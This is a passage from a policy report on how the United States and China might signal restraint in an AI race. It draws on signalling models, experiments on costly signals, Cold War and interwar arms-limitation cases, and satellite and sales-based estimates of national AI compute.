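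Which effect matters more depends partly on how hostile and capable the rival is. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Sharing information with such a state is safer than sharing it with a bitter enemy that is close behind.

In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks ignorance is the greater danger, because states that cannot judge each other's progress will assume the worst. She would prefer a fast race that rivals can follow through published evaluations and the amount of compute in use, though she concedes that a state that discloses alone may put itself at a disadvantage. Her view conflicts with that of Armstrong and colleagues less than it seems to, because she is mainly worried about governments blundering into conflict, while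 they are worried about a developer causing an accident.

A state could avoid some of the trouble by disclosing what it is doing instead of how capable its systems are. In the RAND model, a country needs to know whether its rival has accelerated, but not the rival's test scores. Proof that a laboratory has stopped a large training run, or that national compute is below an agreed cap, would help to show this. Such disclosure still reveals something about capability, since a rival that knows the cap also knows roughly how much compute it needs to catch up.

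The leader could also offer the rival something in return for not racing. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the rival gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The pact needs no outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is a suitable size.

### How much is there to win?

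Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the prize to be close to total. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they suggest that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. They expect rivals to sabotage any bid for such a monopoly, by means ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centers. Fear of sabotage would deter states from trying, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics in AI Frontiers, argues that building superintelligence itself creates the tension between rivals, and that suitable measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into stable deterrence.

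If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about the size of the prize, a signal of restraint has to be very strong. If we again assume that subjugation would be ten times as bad as a preventive conflict, a rival will tolerate at most a 10 percent chance of it. The signal would have to keep ruling out hidden programmes almost completely, because a rival that failed to detect one successful bid for monopoly might never get a chance to respond. Leaving data centres open to attack could also signal restraint, since a state planning such a bid would want to protect them.

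Mazarr argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026) that this threat of sabotage is neither credible nor safe. Without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Neither would know when to strike, because there is no obvious threshold and intelligence about the other's progress would be unreliable. Each would watch the other with near paranoia.

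Mazarr also expects a smaller prize. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and that its benefits will often take years to arrive because people must still validate discoveries and manufacture goods. No single step would then let one state impose its will. If the worst plausible loss were only twice as bad as a preventive conflict, the same rival would tolerate up to a 50 percent risk of that loss. Partial and reversible signals would be more useful, because the rival would have time to respond if they proved false.

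This depends on progress staying gradual even when AI does most AI research, and Hendrycks and his co-authors would dispute that assumption. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model, but he says this could change if a single profound threshold appeared.

Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", begins with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes, backed by transparency and restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and AI infrastructure harder to damage. Some of these measures would conflict. He suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, which would protect it from attack but make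 it harder for China to confirm that the United States had no secret programme.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that relies less on restraint. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that it could avoid disaster whichever way AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the RAND model, this would raise *B*, the payoff from coming second. The United States would then gain less by racing and need less confidence in China to hold back.

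This strategy relies least on signals, but it works only if a state can survive losing the race. American resilience would do little to protect China, and Chinese planners might see American counters to their forces as preparations for an attack. To lower China's fear of coming second, the United States would have to tolerate Chinese defences that made American weapons less effective.

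## Experiments on whether costly signals build trust

Models of reassurance assume that a government works out how much a hostile state would have lost by sending a signal, then changes its beliefs to match. Experimenters have tested whether people do this. Most of their participants were students or members of the public, and most of the signals were threats about territory or troops, not assurances about AI.

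### A laboratory test of Kydd's model

Yoder and Haynes turned Kydd's two-round model into a game and ran it in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. For each play, the computer paired participants at random and assigned each to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Players knew only the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, a half or two thirds.

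Payoffs in the second round were ranked as in Kydd's model. An exploited player earned nothing, each player earned 33 cents if both defected, and a player's preferred outcome paid $1. The first round had the same structure, with payoffs 0.2 to 2 times as large. After the first round, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize, and stated how sure they were.

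As Kydd predicted, a cooperative opening move was a stronger sign of trustworthiness when the first round had higher stakes. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, fewer than 60 percent of cooperative opening moves came from trustworthy players, so such a move revealed little. When it was worth twice as much as the second, that share was nearly 85 percent, but many trustworthy players no longer dared to cooperate. Pairs of trustworthy players therefore did best when the first round's stakes were in between.

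Trustworthy pairs still cooperated much less than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes chose 18 combinations of trust and stakes to favour cooperation, and in 14 of them the model predicts that two trustworthy players will always cooperate in the second round. With all levels of trust taken together, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40 percent. Even when the chance that the partner was trustworthy was two thirds, the highest rate was 54 percent. When that chance was one third, 60 to 80 percent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate at intermediate stakes. Low trust was therefore a more serious obstacle in the laboratory than in Kydd's model.

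Some of this was excessive pessimism. Trustworthy players defected in 43 percent of opening moves where cooperating would have earned them more, given how often other participants actually cooperated. In one such case, cooperating first earned 91 cents on average and defecting first earned 65. Players who defected when they should have cooperated also learned less from their partners. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their estimate of the chance that the partner was trustworthy by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated themselves. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent. Practice did not help, although each session lasted at least 24 plays. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people are disposed to assume the worst and others are not, and that international politics does not force every state to do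 so.

It is unclear how far this applies to governments. A player who was exploited lost at most 67 cents compared with mutual defection. Officials who feared subjugation might be far more cautious, though Yoder and Haynes think experienced policymakers might reason better than students and so cooperate more. Unlike any government watching a foreign AI programme, players also saw each other's moves perfectly and knew the exact odds of meeting a hostile partner.

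The game also had no shifts in power. Exploiting a partner in the first round did not make a player stronger in the second, and neither player could leave the other unable to respond. The experiment therefore does not show whether a signal would keep its value as one side grew stronger, which is what a rival would most want to know about AI.

### Which costs persuade people

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. They all read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person learned about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

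| Kind of cost | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and tied hands made the threat more believable than a costless one. High installment costs had a weaker effect, and the difference between 4.00 and 4.35 could easily be due to chance. For all three, a low cost was no better than none, and the ratings fell slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance. Fearon had suggested that this might happen because a half-hearted signal can reveal that the sender is unwilling to bear the cost of a full one.

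Reducible costs were the exception, since even the low cost raised the rating by almost a full point. Participants read that X had already paid the cost and would get all of it back by carrying out the threat. Quek tentatively suggests that the low cost worked because people find it natural for someone to want their money back, whatever the amount.

If assurances work the same way, a small deposit that a state gets back by keeping its word would persuade rivals more than spending the same amount outright. That would favour schemes such as keeping AI chips in a foreign country. But this experiment did not test assurances. A rival would also have to trust whoever held the deposit, whereas Quek's participants were told that X would be repaid.

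The ratings at zero cost are another reason for caution. They range from 3.11 to 4.45, even though participants in all four versions were rating the same situation, a threat that cost X nothing. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments. Participants apparently reacted to the wording as well as the cost, so it is safer to compare numbers within a row than between rows.

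Quek left out the countries' names, histories and relative strength to isolate the effect of the cost, but real signals come with all of these. When Kertzer and four coauthors repeated a range of survey experiments with varying amounts of background information, more detail weakened the effects.

### When senders and receivers disagree

A signal can distinguish honest senders from dishonest ones even if receivers don't respond to it. *Are Costly Signals More Credible* (Quek 2016) used games with real payoffs, played online and in a laboratory at MIT. Some senders, the resolute ones, had more reason than others to carry out a threat, and any sender could pay a small sunk cost to back it up. In theory, only resolute senders should have paid. They were more likely to pay than the others, so the payment carried information, but receivers gave way equally often whether or not the sender had paid.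 Free threats alone deterred 51 percent of receivers online and 56 percent in the laboratory.

In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) let people make promises that took different amounts of effort. Recipients trusted promises that took more effort more often, but the people who made those promises were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients did not believe that more effort meant more honesty.

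The two experiments used different games, so their results do not contradict each other. Quek's result is discouraging for a state trying to show that it isn't seeking dominance, because the state might accept a burdensome limit on its AI programme and get no credit for it. Bradley's result should worry the state's rivals, who might be won over by a laborious gesture that an aggressive state would make just as readily.

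### Who is reading the signal

Few experiments have used people with real power. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) describes a survey experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, judged the resolve of a country that made costly threats. Both sunk costs and tied hands made legislators think the country more resolute, and the Israeli public reacted similarly. How much legislators believed the signals varied a great deal with their general outlook on foreign policy, but not with their military or political experience.

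A meta-analysis by Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments, each given to both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists tend to exaggerate how differently the two groups decide. This gives some support to researchers who can only study the public. But Yoder and Haynes cite a 2006 study by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz in which undergraduates and military officers differed significantly in their choices and in how they handled uncertainty.

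People's outlook may affect how they judge assurances even more than how they judge threats. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) studied how Americans interpreted conciliatory signals in the context of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. People tended to accept signals that fit their existing beliefs and dismiss those that didn't. The people who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds most, so a costly signal left the public more divided.

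On this evidence, a signal's cost depends partly on the observer, although signalling theory usually treats it as a property of the signal. A sceptic can always decide that the other side gave up little, or had planned the concession anyway. A limit on American AI chips might convince the Chinese officials who already doubted that Washington wanted dominance, but have little effect on those recommending preventive action.

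Americans also seem to weigh hostile and friendly acts unequally. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public, found that people saw the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as hostile, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If governments share this bias, a state that expands its AI programme and later cuts it back by the same amount will not regain the trust it had at the start.

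Governments rarely leave these judgments to one person, but in three large experiments, Kertzer and other coauthors found that group discussion did not correct such errors. They tested several biases that make people more hawkish, including the habit of thinking less of an offer because an opponent made it. Groups were as prone to these biases as individuals, with or without a leader.

Asking people to take the other side's perspective may not help either. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States. They found the kind of thinking that drives a security dilemma in both countries, and it was stronger among Chinese respondents. Taking the other country's perspective often shifted respondents' policy preferences towards escalation. Someone who imagines how threatened a rival feels may conclude that the rival is about to do something dangerous.

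### Domestic policy as a signal

Two states that deeply distrust each other may each find even a small opening concession too risky. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policy often offers a solution, because a government's choices at home can reveal what it wants abroad while giving its rival little to exploit.

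This requires domestic and foreign aims to be at least moderately correlated. For example, a government that tolerates dissent at home may also be more willing to live with liberal states abroad. The state's payoff must also depend mainly on its own choice. If a state cuts its missiles, the result depends heavily on whether its rival does the same. But if it reforms its welfare system, it gets most of the benefits and drawbacks whatever its rival does. McManus and her coauthors call this "independence" and measure it on a scale from 0 to 1.

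In the model, mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Being exploited is worth -*k*, and exploiting the other side is worth *L* to a restrained state. Suppose that state is certain its rival will exploit it, and its opening choice has independence *β*. Cooperating is then worth *β* - (1 - *β*)*k*, and defecting is worth *βL*. The state cooperates if *β* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k* - *L*).

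With the model's illustrative values of *k* = 0.9 and *L* = -0.1, the threshold for independence is 0.45. If independence is only 0.3, a restrained state gets -0.33 from cooperating and -0.03 from defecting, so it defects. If independence is 0.6, it gets 0.24 from cooperating and -0.06 from defecting, so it cooperates even though it expects no cooperation in return. An aggressive state, which values exploitation at 1.5, would get 0.9 from defecting in the same position, so it would defect, and the choice would distinguish it from a restrained state.

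Above the threshold, no opening step is too large for a restrained state to take, unlike in Kydd's model. A government can then start with a dramatic domestic reform and leave the arms control treaty until its rival is less suspicious.

McManus and her coauthors use the end of the Cold War as their main example. Mikhail Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, a year before the United States and the Soviet Union signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Between 1986 and 1988, the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 to 80,000. American officials wrote that such changes had persuaded them the Soviet Union was becoming a different kind of country. But Gorbachev was also making concessions on missiles in those years, so the case cannot show how much the domestic reforms achieved alone.

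Reforms can reassure another state without being liberal. When Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a 1961 coup, American intelligence could not rule out that he was a Communist agent, and the United States at first withheld recognition and aid. Park's crackdown on Communists and his economic reforms then reassured American officials, because they showed that he opposed Communism, the preference that mattered most to them.

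The theory seems promising for AI, since governments make most AI policy at home, and McManus and her coauthors suggest that domestic reforms might eventually help the United States and China start building trust. But the effects of a domestic policy can still depend on what other countries do. How much a country loses by capping its AI compute, for example, depends heavily on whether its rivals keep building, which makes a cap more like cutting missiles than reforming welfare.

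Rules on testing AI before its release are closer to the theory's ideal, because they protect a country's own citizens whatever other countries do. But they reveal little about a state's foreign aims, since a state that wanted to dominate others would also want reliable AI. A better signal would be a policy that a restrained government would want for domestic reasons and an aggressive one would not. Giving an independent regulator the power to block military uses of frontier AI might qualify, as long as rivals believed the regulator was independent.

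## Historical cases of states limiting a military advantage

Governments can go decades without learning whether they were right to trust another state, whereas people in a laboratory game learn this about a partner within minutes. But in four cases from the last century, a state limited or offered to limit part of its military power, and enough records have since come out to give some idea of how its rival interpreted this.

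### Battleships by ratio, 1922

In February 1922, after three months of talks in Washington, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Five-Power Treaty. According to the U.S. Navy's history, the treaty set a ratio for the tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. Japan was allowed three tons for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, or 60 percent, although Japanese naval officers had wanted 70 percent of the American figure.

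Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation to the Washington Naval Conference, overrode the protests of the officers he had brought with him. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, he told them that Japan needed good relations with the United States and sound finances. He also won a ban on further fortification of islands in the Pacific, so the larger American fleet would have fewer strong bases near Japan. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he also saw that the Americans would have to cut their own fleet, which would make it less of a threat, a benefit that did not depend on American goodwill.

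The treaty does fairly well on all three tests. A battleship took years to build, and no navy could hide a finished one. The United States had the industry to outbuild Japan, so an American government that wanted to dominate the Pacific would have given up more by signing than one without that aim. No party could leave before the end of 1936, and leaving required two years' notice.

On a sceptical reading of the Washington Treaty, the Americans gave up ships but kept their lead, and got Japan to accept that lead in writing. Many Japanese officers took this view. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how opposition grew during the 1920s, especially in the Naval General Staff, while the Navy Ministry continued to support arms limitation. The two sides clashed in the early 1930s over a further treaty signed in London. In December 1934 Japan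 gave notice that it would end the Washington Treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held back battleship building for about fourteen years, but it did not change the views of the Japanese naval staff, who resented Japan's smaller share. The Japanese who welcomed it were mostly those who already wanted to save money and stay on good terms with Washington. A fixed ratio for AI compute would probably cause similar resentment in the state with the smaller share.

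### The atomic monopoly, 1946

Sceptics of international control of nuclear weapons later cited the naval agreements as evidence that such arrangements needed strict enforcement. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run much of its wartime research, thought its lead would last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development. They believed that after that, only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could provide security.

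The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. An international authority would control dangerous atomic work and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working. Baruch's one major addition to an earlier draft, according to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, was that violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

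Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of ratification, and the Security Council veto would stay. On July 1, while both proposals were under discussion, American forces exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll.

Cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, give some idea of the Soviet view. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Molotov condemned the plan in a speech that October as a way to preserve the American monopoly. But a scientific adviser had already warned him that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Molotov suggested adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed within two days. In December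 the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented its adoption.

The Wilson Center's commentary gives good reason to doubt that a better American offer would have worked. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Careful drafting at the United Nations does not show that he thought an agreement was possible or even wanted one. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up the American ones.

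The Baruch Plan would have ended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, so a United States that sought dominance would have lost far more by carrying it out than one that did not. But no country had to carry out any of it until all had agreed. Even then, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had collapsed halfway, only the United States would have had them. Those terms made Soviet suspicion reasonable, whatever Stalin's own plans were.

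That summer, Congress took the atomic programme away from the army and put it under a civilian commission. Anyone could read the law, so the change was easy to observe, but it was a poor signal of restraint because making bombs was one of the commission's main jobs. The American stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to more than 150 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. The Wilson Center's summaries of Molotov's cables cover bans, vetoes and inspection, but not which American agency held the bombs.

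### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. American and foreign journalists watched the disposal of the weapons over the next three years, and the government began turning laboratories over to cancer research. In August 1972 it showed some of these laboratories to four Soviet officials led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

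At some point between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a large new programme to make germs better suited to war through genetic engineering. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the international convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and continued the work. Five military facilities took part, along with nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Some of the civilian sites belonged to the Academy of Sciences or the ministries of health and agriculture, and others to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme that any country has run.

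The biological weapons programme was extremely secret, even by Soviet standards. Zilinskas mentions a two-volume study in which the word "biological" never appears, though it was based on interviews with former Soviet planners and analysts between 1990 and 1993. Western governments grasped the programme's full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

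Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons program was genuine, but it reassured few people in Moscow, partly because many never heard an honest account of it. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known better but did not necessarily pass the facts on. There was also a theory that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, which no tour of a closed laboratory could disprove. Soviet officials who knew about Biopreparat, a civilian организation that hid their own country's weapons work, had good reason to find that plausible.

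From 1959 the FBI ran an army sergeant named Cassidy as a double agent, who fed his Soviet handlers false evidence of a large American chemical weapons programme. According to Lobster's *Cold War Stories*, the historian Raymond Garthoff has said that the operation may have spurred Soviet work on deadlier chemical and biological agents. If he is right, the operation undermined the restraint that another part of the American government was advertising.

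Distrust was only one motive, and perhaps not the main one. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a politically skilled biochemist, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen decades behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko. He supposedly remarked that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Some defence ministry officials thought germ weapons pointless for a country with so many nuclear ones. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case, but they lost the argument.

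A government seeking dominance could have made the same decision as the United States. The Americans closed the programme partly because biological weapons lacked military usefulness, and they kept their nuclear arsenal, so abandoning the programme would have done little to hinder such a government's plans. The decision was also easy to reverse, since a small laboratory can restart work without anyone outside noticing. Journalists could watch the Americans destroy weapons, but neither they nor Petrovsky could confirm that there were no others.

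The Soviet signature was worth even less as evidence, because it cost nothing to a state that had already decided to cheat.

### Gorbachev's concessions, 1985 to 1989

In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. American officials called the halt propaganda and went on testing. Other countries could detect large underground explosions with seismographs, so the halt was observable, but it was very easy to reverse, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

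The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed that December, was a much stronger signal, because a state could not quickly replace missiles it had destroyed in front of inspectors. It eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,400 miles. The two sides had destroyed more than 2,600 by June 1991, and the Soviet Union destroyed over twice as many as the United States, according to the Center for History and New Media. The treaty also introduced new forms of verification. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that most of the proposals for more intrusive inspections and deeper cuts came from the Soviet side. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew.

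Critics objected that it left Soviet superiority in conventional forces intact. Gorbachev addressed this at the United Nations on December 7, 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops from a force of about five million, along with 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft. He asked for nothing in return. Sources disagree on how many of the troops were to leave Eastern Europe. The National Security Archive (2008) gives 50,000, while Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, gives 240,000.

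The announcement astonished American intelligence analysts, who had predicted in a formal estimate two weeks earlier that the Soviets would hold out for mutual cuts. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, was briefing senators when the news arrived. He told them that anyone who had predicted such a cut a week before would have been called crazy, and that his analysts had struggled to get anyone to consider even a cut of 50,000 or 60,000.

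The incoming administration of George H. W. Bush still did not change its mind about Soviet aims. Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, later described the speech as "a largely rhetorical flourish". In January 1989 he said publicly that Gorbachev was using a peace offensive to make trouble within the Western alliance. A presidential directive that September called for changes in Soviet forces and institutions that could "only be reversed at great cost, economically and politically". By October, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the withdrawals were going ahead as promised, but added that most made military sense.

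Bowen's explanation, based on American records of nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, is that officials judge a signal less by how much the other country gives up than by whether its leader has put his own position at risk. Gorbachev had plainly taken that risk. When he told the Politburo about the unilateral cuts, he left out the numbers because he expected the army to resist. Bush and Scowcroft accepted that he might be sincere, but they feared he had gone so far that hardliners would remove him and undo what he had done. Their fear was reasonable, since hardliners did attempt a coup in August 1991. Taking this kind of risk makes a leader more believable, but it also makes him more likely to be replaced.

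Bush began to revise his view only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. By then communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe and Soviet troops had not intervened. It also became clear that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist these changes and badly needed Western help. The troop cuts, the meeting, the events in Eastern Europe and Soviet weakness all gave American leaders reason to revise their view, so it is hard to say how far the cuts alone would have changed it. Bowen finds that neither these cuts nor the Soviet troop cuts of 1956 and 1960 were enough by themselves.

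The Soviet troop cut of 1960 helps explain American caution. Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would reduce his forces to about 2.4 million, and the Eisenhower administration believed him. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, reasoned that Khrushchev could give up troops because he now relied on missiles. The administration therefore turned its attention to the missiles, which it had no right to inspect.

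Sceptics can also argue that Gorbachev was giving up an arms race he could no longer afford. Reagan's adviser Frank Carlucci said before the 1987 summit that "the Soviets need more from us than we need from them." Gorbachev told the Politburo in November 1988 that the country was spending more than twice as much as the United States on its military, and that publishing the true figures would wreck his foreign policy. A state that expects to lose an arms race gives up less by leaving it, even if its aims are aggressive.

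The National Security Archive is more sympathetic to Gorbachev and more critical of Washington. It argues that a treaty halving long-range nuclear arsenals was within reach in early 1989, and that American hesitation delayed such cuts by at least a year. Gorbachev's concessions generally grew larger, as Kydd's model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* recommends, but Bush and Scowcroft learned little from each one and mostly waited to see what would happen next.

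### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of these states gave up a lead that it expected to be decisive and lasting. The United States kept its naval advantage over Japan in 1922 and its atomic bombs in 1946. After 1969 it destroyed its germ weapons, which it thought it could do without. The Soviet Union was falling behind in 1988. These cases offer no precedent for a country pausing AI development while it is ahead and believes that the winner will dominate everyone else.

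Ships and missiles are also unusually easy to limit. Inspectors can count them, and a country that scraps a battleship keeps no copy of it. Much of a country's strength in AI lies in trained models, which engineers can copy, and in better algorithms, which outsiders may be unable to observe. A cap on chips could meet the same response as Khrushchev's troop cuts if the rival believed the cap but suspected that progress now came from somewhere else.

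Battleships and nuclear missiles have almost no civilian uses, so governments could save money by limiting them. Katō and Gorbachev both wanted relief from military spending. AI has many civilian uses, so limiting it would cost a government money, and its finance ministry would probably oppose the limits.

Atomic energy and biology are closer to AI in this respect, and they are also the two cases in which reassurance failed most clearly. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which draws lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan, points out that many early proposals for controlling atomic energy began from the fact that it had both civilian and military uses. Biology may be the closer match, because the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme inside institutes that also did ordinary civilian work. An inspector touring a rival's data center would be no better able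 than Petrovsky to rule out hidden work elsewhere.

A pause in AI training could also end faster than the naval limits did. Japan's notice in 1934 gave the other powers two years' warning before the limits ended, and new battleships would take years more to build. A company with idle chips and a saved copy of its model could restart a paused training run within days.

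## Measuring national AI compute and capping its growth

AI chips are the easiest part of a state's AI programme for rivals to count, because they are expensive physical objects, only a few companies make them, and large numbers of them need buildings and power supplies that satellites can photograph. If rivals can count them accurately enough, a state could show restraint by declaring how many it has or by limiting how fast it adds more.

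### What outsiders can see

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centers mainly from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power they draw. At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. They then work out which chips the owner was probably buying at the time and how many of them the estimated power would run. They give the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many calculations per second.

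These power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building that size. Several independent sources of evidence help narrow the range. For OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, the analysts had six, including the substations and gas turbines on the site, and these gave estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts per building.

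Permits are most useful in the United States, where backup diesel generators normally need one and many local governments put the documents online. In China, analysts depend more on images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when the land was cleared. The analysts concluded that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because moving fans had left coloured blurs in a satellite picture. By August 2026, three buildings were operating, with a total capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about fourteen times that capacity.

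Chip shipments can also be estimated from company accounts. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's AI hardware revenue by estimated prices, which gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025, about 15 percent below the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive disclosed. Estimates for Huawei, China's main chip designer, are much less certain. For 2025 they range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, though the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which these chips need, also limits how many Huawei could have made.

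### American and Chinese compute in 2026

About 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That estimate uses customs records and includes chips made in China. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts worldwide sales from 2022 to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Applying those shares to that total gives roughly 14 million for the United States and 2 million for China.

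Both figures are already out of date. The compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google, as much as China's total stock of AI compute nine months earlier.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese companies can use a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips in other countries, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

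| Where the compute comes from | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

A second analyst at ChinaTalk instead estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for its workloads, and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their work with each other until they had finished. Their agreement is encouraging, but the second method involved a lot of guessing, and ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is accurate to within an order of magnitude.

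### What the estimates miss

More than half of ChinaTalk's total comes from the two sources that are hardest for outsiders to observe. Renting is mostly legal. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. King estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is all the compute that anyone could rent, and King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower bound. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

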